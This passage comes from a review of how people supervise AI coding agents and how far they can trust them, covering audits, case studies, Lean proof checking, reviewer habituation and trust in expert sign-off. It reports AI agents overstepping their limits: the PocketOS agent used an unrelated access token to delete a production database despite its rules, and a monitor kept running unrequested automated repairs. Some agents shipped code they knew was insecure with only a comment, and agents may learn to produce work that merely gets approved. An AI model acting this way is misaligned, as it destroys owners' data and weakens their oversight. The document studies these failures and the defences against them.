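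In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. The owner can ask for a fix before she puts the page online if the warning is in the agent's closing message, but she will probably never read it if it appears only as a comment in the code.

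## Case reports of work checked by non-experts and by machines

Audits and usage records cover many projects but reveal little about how any one person supervised an agent. Case reports follow a single project closely. They can show that a method of oversight is possible and how it goes wrong, but not how often it works or fails, partly because people tend to write up unusual projects and dramatic failures.

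### A healthcare platform run by a non-programmer

In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) describe an operator without formal software training who used agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice. The software handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She could not have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her answers with six months of project records, such as decision logs and incident reports.

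She worked out her method by trial and error, adding checks as things went wrong. It came to have six steps:

1. The coding agent read a rulebook, the current task lists and stored instructions for recurring jobs. Each session started fresh, so these files carried the lessons of earlier ones.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
3. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests.
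4. A second agent, which had not seen the development conversation, reviewed the change.
5. The change went to staging, a private trial version of the platform, where the operator tried it out.
6. She decided whether to release it to production, the live version that the practice used.

She also commissioned wider audits, in which new agents searched the software and its records for problems that the ordinary reviews had missed. For difficult decisions, she sent the same brief to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which answered without seeing one another's replies. But the coding agent, reviewers and auditors were all Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots.

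The operator delegated the programming and much of the technical review, but not the decisions with lasting effects. Agents could propose code, findings and new lessons for later sessions, but she chose which lessons to keep and which changes to release. The system's design and file permissions also prevented the agents from accessing production data. This is a stronger safeguard than telling an agent to leave the data alone, because it still works if the agent ignores or misreads its instructions.

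Staging worked well for visible outcomes, because she could open a page and judge whether it behaved as she intended. She could not see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had run to the end, so she relied on reports from other software. The clearest failures occurred in these cases.

### Checks that failed

Several monitors on the platform's backups checked only that intermediate events had happened, not that a usable backup existed. A monitor that confirms only that a backup job started and finished on time would report success every morning, even if nobody could restore the shop owner's orders from the backup.

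One of the operator's audits stopped running without reporting a failure. A stopped audit reports no problems, so it can look just like one that ran and found none.

Another report's pass rate excluded checks that returned no result. If a platform had 50 checks, of which 40 passed and ten never ran, its pass rate would be 40 out of 40, or 100%, although only 80% of the checks had passed. The pass rate could also rise if a failing check stopped returning results.

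The most serious incident involved a monitor that could act on its own findings. It wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted operations. If the monitor had only been able to send a message, the operator would have received a false alarm and could have ignored it.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these incidents to ask about any automatic check. Does it measure the intended outcome or only a proxy? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing results stay visible? Are its powers limited enough that a wrong result cannot immediately do harm? A non-expert can ask all four without reading code, although she may need help with the answers. She still has to ask them if she adds another reviewing agent, because she has to find out what that agent looked at.

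### Testing the tests

The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had particular failures recreated, then confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. Programmers use a similar method called mutation testing, in which they plant small faults in a program and count how many its tests detect.

Planting a known fault gives a non-expert direct evidence of whether a check works, even if she cannot read it. The shop owner, for example, could ask her agent to remove the login check from a private copy of the refund page, filled with invented orders. She would log out and open an order in her browser to confirm the fault was there, then run the security test. If the test passed, it would have missed the fault. If it failed, she would have the agent restore the login check and run the test again, to make sure it doesn't fail every time.

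The method works only for failures that someone has thought of. The operator started with problems she had already encountered. Whenever she confirmed one, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and record any lesson for later sessions. This adds to the list of known faults but may never uncover a new kind.

Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside references that had not been used to build them, to see what her list lacked. Two were OWASP's lists of the top ten security risks, one for web applications and one for the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The others were a list of 25 dangerous software weaknesses and the relevant parts of the US security rule for electronic health records. Her existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

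That is a good score for someone without training, but it does not show that the platform was secure. Fifteen items had no check, and an attacker may need only one gap. An item counts as covered if some check addresses it, but the check may not work, as happened with the backup monitors. General lists can also miss faults specific to one platform. The references are public, so the Claude models' training data may have included them, and the score may partly reflect that rather than how well her method uncovers risks.

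The operator helped create both the platform and its checks, which may have made the account too favourable. The reported failures are probably its most reliable part, since she had little reason to exaggerate them and the researchers concentrated on incidents they could compare with records. The study had no second platform for comparison, so it cannot show that her workflow reduced the number of defects. The workflow also did not include a review by a software engineer, so we don't know what one would have found. By the end, she had spent months running tests, audits and a staging site, which gave her more experience than an ordinary beginner, and few owners of small shops would do that much work to build a refund page.

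Still, the case shows that someone without software training can run a fairly complicated platform and discover that some of her own checks are broken. She found the broken checks largely by asking what each one had examined, which takes careful reasoning about evidence more than programming skill.

### The PocketOS deletion

An agent with too much access can do damage before anyone can review its work. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

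The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when its login details did not work. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. An access token works like a password for programs. Crane had created this one to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. This deleted the database within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups.

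Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, calls Crane an experienced developer and reports that he rejects the description of PocketOS as a vibe-coding project gone wrong. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules and was watching from his computer when it deleted the data. Because Crane could program, the case is poor evidence about what non-experts miss.

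This case is also poor evidence about code review. A reviewer reads code before its release, but this agent deleted the data while it was still working, before there was anything to review. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible. The token allowed far more than its purpose required, the agent could read a file it did not need, and the command ran without any delay or request for confirmation. The safety rules could not make up for this because they were only text for the model to follow. Crane himself concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

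When asked afterwards to explain the deletion, the agent said it had guessed that only staging would be affected. This reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can give a plausible explanation for an action whether or not it matches what led to the action. The command and the token's permissions are firmer evidence, and Railway confirms both.

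Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane that the token gave more access than the work required. But Crane writes that every token had full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed, although Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both men had reasons to blame the other side, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. By either account, an experienced developer did not know what his own token could do. Someone could have found out beforehand by reviewing the agent's access, a separate task from reviewing its code.

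Abdelwahab adds that volumes deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to both.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway still had backups of the missing data, but the deletion had made them look unavailable on its website. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

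Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident at Replit, whose coding agent deleted data from a production database. Replit likewise responded by limiting the damage its agent could do. The company separated development databases from production ones, improved its tools for undoing changes and began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

Such limits suit non-experts because a developer or hosting company can set them once, and they hold whether or not the user understands what the agent is doing. If the shop owner's agent can reach only a copy of her order database, it cannot delete the original. But the finished refund page must read real orders, and restricting the agent while it builds the page will not reveal that the page shows those orders to strangers.

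### What a proof checker settles

Tests of the refund page cover only the requests that someone tries, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible case, and a computer can check the proof. That check deserves far more trust than a green light from a backup monitor, provided people know exactly what the computer checked.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One day is far too short for anyone to have checked the rest, so three in 722 can't be taken as the error rate.

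About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a computer program that checks proofs. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem that Lean addresses as a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result. A person or an AI model rewrites a proof as Lean code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers then have to trust the kernel but not the author, since an invalid step fails whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

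The kernel is itself software, and Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. One protection is to run the same proof through several kernels. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels written in different programming languages, and a false proof that exploits a bug in one would probably fail in another.

Even a perfect kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, the version of the theorem written in Lean. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a proof can pass this check even if the statement does not mean what the reader thinks.

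Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of it and readers might think the original theorem had been proved.

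OpenAI's release has a related gap. In around 38 of 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who sees the code beside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole paper.

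A mathematician who can read Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, and much faster than they could check a long proof. But some statements rest on long chains of definitions. Axiom, which builds an AI system for mathematics, announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in its statement. Some of them define the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general family, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The author argues that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

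A machine check also needs a person to run it. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author made no claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory that could process it. The author had also isolated the code from the rest of the computer, a precaution that PocketOS lacked, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

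Many of OpenAI's papers have not yet gone through all these tests, although the author has no reason to expect any to fail. The tests mostly show how much each Lean file proves.

A proof checker therefore changes the expert's job more than it removes it. Liehr and colleagues wrote their guide for mathematicians who want language models to turn their papers into Lean code. They urge those mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even though the models write them. A non-mathematician could run Lean and learn that a proof was valid without understanding what it proved.

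Programmers can apply the same method to software. Lean's slides describe how an AI converted zlib, a library for compressing data, into Lean and proved a theorem about the result. The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data within a chosen size limit returns the original. This would also be true if the compressor and decompressor both left the data unchanged, so the theorem does not establish that the program makes files smaller, which a simple test can show.

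The most useful theorem about the refund page would be that nobody can obtain a customer's record without logging in as staff. The shop owner could understand this sentence and confirm that it is what she wants. But a formal version would have to define "record" and "logging in", and she would need someone who can read those definitions to tell her whether the formal statement matches her sentence. The proof would also cover only the code that someone had included, so another page that reads the same database could still leak the records.

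## How experts check agents' work, and what they miss

The shop owner can hire a developer to read her refund page's code. How much that helps depends on how developers check an agent's work in practice.

### Before, during and after the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and sorted their accounts into four forms of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They plan the task with the agent, split it into small pieces and sometimes write a few crucial lines themselves to show what they want. They may watch the agent work, and they review the result.

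They rarely watched the agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the tasks were so small that it was easier to wait for the result. Correcting an agent partway through a task also worked badly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a task, so the categories partly reflect the questions. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked at the researchers' own company. But Park and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They watched 19 developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervise. They used the drawings and sessions to expand Sheridan's five functions into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach,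 fix by hand and update assets. Teaching now comes mostly after review, when the developer knows what the agent got wrong. Updating assets means saving recurring guidance so that later tasks can reuse it.

How closely developers read an agent's code seems to depend on whether they know the field. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) observed 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience. The nine working within their expertise carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read its code. They watched its decisions, tried out the program and, in two cases, refused to let it install extra software. The thirteenth developer wrote the code himself.

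The developers also kept tasks small. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Being watched may have made all the developers more careful than usual.

### What a non-expert could copy

The three developers on unfamiliar tasks supervised without reading all the code, so the shop owner could copy some of what they did. Other practices depend on technical knowledge:

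| Practice | Could the shop owner do it? |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can reach | Yes, once someone shows her which settings matter |
| Ask for a plan before any code | Yes, but she can judge only the parts about her shop |
| Work in small steps and keep earlier versions | Yes |
| Save each correction as a standing instruction | Yes |
| Compare the result with the requirements | Yes, for requirements she knows about |
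| Read every change | No |
| Judge whether the tests are good enough | Partly, by planting a fault and seeing whether they catch it |

Many professionals, too, compare the result with the requirements. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 63% said they did this when reviewing an agent's code, and 56% said they inspected the changed lines.

Beginners also seem to focus on whether the work suits its purpose. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed 172 occasions when first-year software engineering students reported intervening to deal with an AI's output. About 74% involved a poor fit with the task, such as an answer that was too generic, and 17% involved an error. Much of the coursework was design rather than programming, which partly explains the difference. The students also couldn't report errors they had missed, so the low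 figure for errors doesn't mean the AI made few.

Copying experts' practices doesn't give a non-expert their judgement. The owner can forbid the agent to delete her backups, but she may not know which folder holds them. Limits still seem worthwhile. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 80 people who build software engineering agents. About 81% rated it effective to enforce limits on high-risk actions outside the agent's written instructions, for example by restricting its access or requiring a person's permission.

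### The shortcuts experts take

Experts often don't read an agent's code, even when they can. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted they were no judge of Go.

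Relying on tests is especially risky when the agent writes them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests aren't independent evidence if the same AI wrote both them and the code. An agent that forgets the refund page's login check will probably also forget to test for it, so every test will pass.

Some of the developers knew that this shortcut was only as reliable as the tests. One suggested that people should take full responsibility for the test cases and could then ignore the code entirely. This would still be demanding work for an expert, like a mathematician's task of confirming that a Lean statement means what it should.

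Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary because developers cannot inspect everything an agent does. Their interviews show that experts take these shortcuts but don't measure how many faults experts miss as a result.

### More code than anyone can read

Lyu and colleagues also interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, mostly at large technology companies. One said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need more than 37 hours, about a full working week, to read 15,000 lines.

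Other developers report the same problem. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, but reading code alone would not have revealed the command that deleted PocketOS's database.

Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for what builds up when a team accepts working code before anyone can explain it or change it safely. The team knows it has put off understanding the code, but carries on because the software runs. One interviewee said they knew the code contained a "landmine" but had to continue. Some teams now have AI maintain the code as well. About 54% of survey respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the twelve practices in the survey.

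One interviewee was less worried and compared agents to compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Programmers once distrusted compilers and checked their output, but most eventually stopped. The comparison is less apt than it seems, because a compiler translates a precise program by fixed rules, while an agent has to decide what a loosely worded request leaves out, such as whether the refund page needs a login check.

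*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) supports the worry about understanding. In its experiment, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Each student was randomly assigned either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code, which is a large difference.

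All the students then had to extend their games with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent started from better code but did not do much better.

Careful review might narrow the gap in understanding. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for six who accepted changes by sending the next request. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

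These scores don't measure how many faults a reviewer would miss, because the students answered mostly from memory and a reviewer can open the code. The loss of understanding matters more for developers who supervise their own agents than for the shop owner's freelancer, who would be reading unfamiliar code whether a person or an agent wrote it. Those developers used to understand the code because they had written it, and now they have to learn it some other way.

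### Repeated approvals

Even a reviewer with enough time may become less careful after approving a long run of good work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 reviews of agents' proposed changes to open-source software. They compared the earlier and later reviews by 400 people who had each done at least ten.

Approvals of agents' changes rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last tenth of reviews. In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

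Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. The agents were updated during the period, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. Approvals followed each person's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts somewhat against better agents being the whole explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate, because everyone gains experience as time passes. People may also have started giving agents easier changes, although the typical size of agents' changes did not shrink.

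A more direct test would be to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating reviewers and having them record their own view before they see the agent's. The owner could test her freelancer by telling him that some of the pages he reviews may contain planted faults, then including a copy of the refund page without its login check. She would learn little about his catch rate from one page, but if he missed the fault, she would have a good reason to look for someone else.

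Mitchell and colleagues also discuss "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to an agent's repeated requests for permission. It can affect non-experts as easily as developers. If the owner has already approved thirty-nine harmless commands, she will probably approve the fortieth without reading it.

### Losing practice

Skill may also fade when experts stop doing the work. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in *Ironies of automation* (1983). As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises it, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, and their skills for those tasks fade through disuse. It also requires them to monitor the machine, which people are bad at doing for long. An operator may therefore have to take over at the most difficult moment after months without practice.

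Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train the next agent, and the agent learns to produce work that gets approved without much scrutiny. Each step is plausible, but their position paper does not measure the loop.

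The evidence they cite for skill loss is mostly indirect. It includes research on other kinds of automation, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of losing concentration. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so the interviews are not fully independent support.

Other studies measure things related to skill loss rather than skill loss itself. Balepur and colleagues tested how well students understood one piece of code after a single session, and Yu and colleagues tracked reviewers' behaviour rather than their ability. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees, who had more than 16 years' experience, had written no code in six months but had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines. We don't know whether that person now reviews code less well. To test for skill loss, researchers could have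 developers look for planted faults without AI before and after a year of delegating, and compare them with developers who had kept writing code.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but with an agent they have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to think supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that the supervisor's skills decline.

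The owner has no programming skill to lose, but she depends on other people's. If beginners use agents from the start and never learn to program properly, she may eventually find it harder to hire a good reviewer.

### When the agent may know better than the expert

So far the expert has known more than the agent, at least about the fault in question, but that is no longer a safe assumption in every field. Specialists in theoretical physics supplied 50 unpublished problems with known answers for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone in Codex with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

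Several correct AI answers were at first marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. A company that used those solutions to check the agent's work would have rejected correct answers.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined AI answers that had been marked wrong on several physics benchmarks, each in their own subfield. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they attributed four of 152 apparent errors to the AI and the other 148 to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. In one case, the grading program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. For these three benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which the model had apparently failed every time, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked right.

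An expert's disagreement is weaker evidence that an agent is wrong when the agent is very accurate. Suppose an agent gets 2% of 1,000 problems wrong, an expert who solves them separately gets 5% wrong (a figure invented for illustration), and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert correctly solves 19 of the 20 problems the agent gets wrong, but also gets 49 wrong that the agent gets right. Leaving aside the one problem they both get wrong, they disagree on 68 problems, and the agent is right on 49 of them. Always siding with the expert would increase the number of wrong answers from 20 to 50.

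Investigating each disagreement between the expert and the agent could still expose 19 of the agent's 20 mistakes, but it might take 1,000 days of an expert's time. Testing the agent's answers in special cases where the result is already known would take less of that time.

Experts also decide what the question should be. Ansari and colleagues' physicists kept 49 of the 50 problems in one benchmark but had to repair 29 of them, for instance by stating a missing assumption. Chandra and colleagues argue that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after physicists have built a theory, chosen a question to ask of it and turned that question into something they can calculate. Noticing a missing assumption in a physics problem is much like noticing that nobody asked for a login check, since an agent can do exactly what it was asked and still leave the gap.

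### How much more an expert catches

*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes from problems like these that human review of agents' code provides no genuine assurance. It argues that people approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so a separate agent should review the code and call in a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky enough.

That goes too far, because a check that misses many faults can still be useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, about 40 percentage points more than beginners, although the groups were very small. The proposal also depends on the reviewing agent detecting when its judgment is unreliable, which it may not do if it tends to miss the same faults as the first agent.

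Records from real projects provide weak evidence that human review helps. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) reports that the maintenance burden from agents' code is largest in projects that accept it without review. But those projects may be careless in other ways too, so the lack of review may not explain the whole difference.

Agent-written code is not always riskier than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' changes to popular open-source projects contained signs of security problems no more often than people's changes did. In SWE-chat, by contrast, agent-written code had a higher rate of security warnings. The agents in the open-source projects may have done better because people gave them small, well-specified tasks, but they may also have written more cautious code. The projects later reversed some agents' changes much more often than others',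 so reviewers' time may be better spent on some agents' work than on others'.

An expert's review is best compared with whatever check the owner would otherwise use. A developer may catch fewer mistakes in her refund rules than she does. He will probably catch many more problems with access to customer records than she would alone, but perhaps not many more than she would with a good checklist and a reviewing agent. None of these studies compares those options on a project that took days to build.

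Experts' time is also limited, and sign-off rules such as the one reported at Amazon increase demand for it. If the owner can afford three hours of a developer's time, skimming all the code would probably reveal fewer of the faults that matter to her customers than three specific checks: trying to open customers' orders without logging in, restoring last night's backup and testing what the agent's access tokens can do.

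## Why people want an expert to have checked

Even if a good checklist and a reviewing agent would find as many faults in the refund page as a developer would, the shop owner might still want a developer to look at it, and many people would feel the same. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults what they would want if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted just the human.

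The 81% may have expected two readers to catch more than one reader would, which the question didn't rule out. That can't explain why the other 14% chose the less accurate reader, though some of them may not have accepted the premise that this reader was less accurate.

### Four reasons

The developer may catch errors that other checks miss. The owner can also ask him questions, such as whether a warning matters, and blame him if the page leaks customers' records. His approval may reassure her no matter how carefully he checked the page.

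In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a research review, mentions versions of all four reasons. It adds that even a human with a purely symbolic role can make an automated process feel familiar, much as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays with a phone.

The review casts doubt on the first reason. It reports that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and that human involvement tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate.

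A developer usually offers all four benefits together, so hiring one doesn't reveal which of them the owner is paying for. An experiment could remove them one at a time:

| Reason for wanting an expert | The preference should weaken if |
|---|---|
| He catches more errors | people learn that his review adds no accuracy |
| She can question him | nobody can reach him afterwards |
| She can blame him | someone else has already agreed to cover any loss |
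| He reassures her | she already feels sure of her decision |

Reassurance is hard to isolate because any of the other three reasons could produce it. It counts as a separate reason only if an expert's approval still reassures people who don't expect it to improve the work or give them anyone to question or blame.

### A banker's approval

Yang, Bauer and colleagues came closest to such a test in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans.

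The researchers trained an AI model on more than a million past loans. The model used seven facts about a loan, such as its size and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default. It was right 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They had the final say on whether to recommend the investment, and they could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

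The bankers used their own judgement, and their final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time. But the joint advice was not clearly more or less accurate than the AI's, since the difference of about three percentage points could be due to chance.

In the second stage, 130 customers visiting two branches received 100 euros to invest, or keep, for each of ten loans. They decided once without advice and once with it, and at least a tenth of them would receive the actual proceeds of one decision. The researchers randomly assigned each customer one of three labels:

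| Label the customer saw | Actual source of the advice | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI alone | 45 |
| Banker working with AI | Bankers working with AI | 42 |
| Banker | Bankers working with AI | 43 |

Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it was labelled as coming from a banker working with AI than when the label mentioned only AI. This figure allows for differences between the two sets of advice, which differed on whether to invest in two of the ten loans. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when the label mentioned a banker and 68% when it didn't.

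The effect was 21.3 points on riskier loans and 9.4 points on safer ones, where it was not statistically significant. But with so few customers, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Customers followed the advice about as often when the label mentioned only a banker as when it mentioned both a banker and an AI. So they don't seem to have followed it because they thought the two would make up for each other's weaknesses. They might still have thought bankers were better than AI at judging loans.

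In an online experiment with 87 people, Yang and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it about 7 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI. Before seeing any advice, participants had on average expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time and AI to be right close to 70% of the time. Their expectations of accuracy did not explain whose advice they followed.

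The researchers attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser. A banker's involvement increased this trust among people who were unsure of their own decisions, and people who felt more of it followed the advice more.

The evidence that expected accuracy doesn't explain the banker's effect is stronger than the evidence that emotional trust does. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of it unexplained. The researchers also measured emotional trust after people had made their decisions, and following someone's advice might make a person feel better about the adviser.

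People may also want to share the blame with an expert. In an experiment with 87 people, those who had a banker were about 14 percentage points more likely to say that responsibility for the decision was not theirs alone. That difference could be due to chance, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. Being able to ask questions probably mattered less, because the bankers had finished their work before the customers saw it.

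### When a human supervisor doesn't help

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), published in the journal *Psychology and Marketing*, seems to contradict the bank's results. In its first experiment, people read the same investment report, labeled as the work of a human, an AI whose workings were hidden, an AI whose workings were visible, or an AI under human supervision. Readers found the supervised AI the least credible. However, the labels had only small effects on credibility and none on how people invested.

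The second experiment compared five things that readers might infer from a report's source. Of these, the belief that someone competent had reviewed the work best explained how credible readers found the report.

Both results can be true if the labels led people to imagine different amounts of checking. The bank told customers that the advice came from a banker who had worked with an AI, so they could assume a professional had considered each loan. Readers can't tell from the label "human-supervised" whether the supervisor read the report, understood finance or could change anything. The label may even make them wonder why the AI needed supervision.

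A hiring experiment offers some support for this explanation. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to rate three fictional job applicants, then showed them a recommendation and let them revise their ratings. They scored how far people moved towards the recommendation. Someone who first gave an applicant 60 points, saw a recommendation of 80 and moved to 65 would score 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way.

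| What the researchers told participants | Average movement |
|---|---|
| The recommendation comes from an AI | 0.06 |
| A colleague used the AI to reach it | 0.25 |
| An experienced colleague verified the AI's recommendation | 0.33 |
| The participant can set the AI's priorities | 0.30 |

Only verification made a statistically significant difference compared with the AI alone, but 0.25 and 0.33 are too close to show that verification works better than a colleague's use of the AI. Letting participants set the AI's priorities worked about as well as either, so people may have been responding more to a sense of control than to anyone's expertise.

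Zysk and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that fit the explanation. Reis and colleagues found that people were no more willing to follow advice from a human who used AI than advice from an AI. Haupt and colleagues found that customers reacted more positively when a human was clearly in control.

The wording of the labels probably doesn't fully explain why bank customers changed their investments in response to a label while readers of the investment report did not. The customers were in their own bank's branch, so a banker's involvement may have meant more to them than an unnamed supervisor's did to the report's readers. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since fewer than 50 people at the bank received each label. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of label on the same advice.

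Labels may also matter less when people can judge the content themselves. In an experiment reported in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026), more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The arguments changed readers' views by almost ten points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most readers can judge such arguments themselves, but few can tell whether a stranger will repay a loan. If that explains the difference, an expert's name should matter a great deal for something like a login check.

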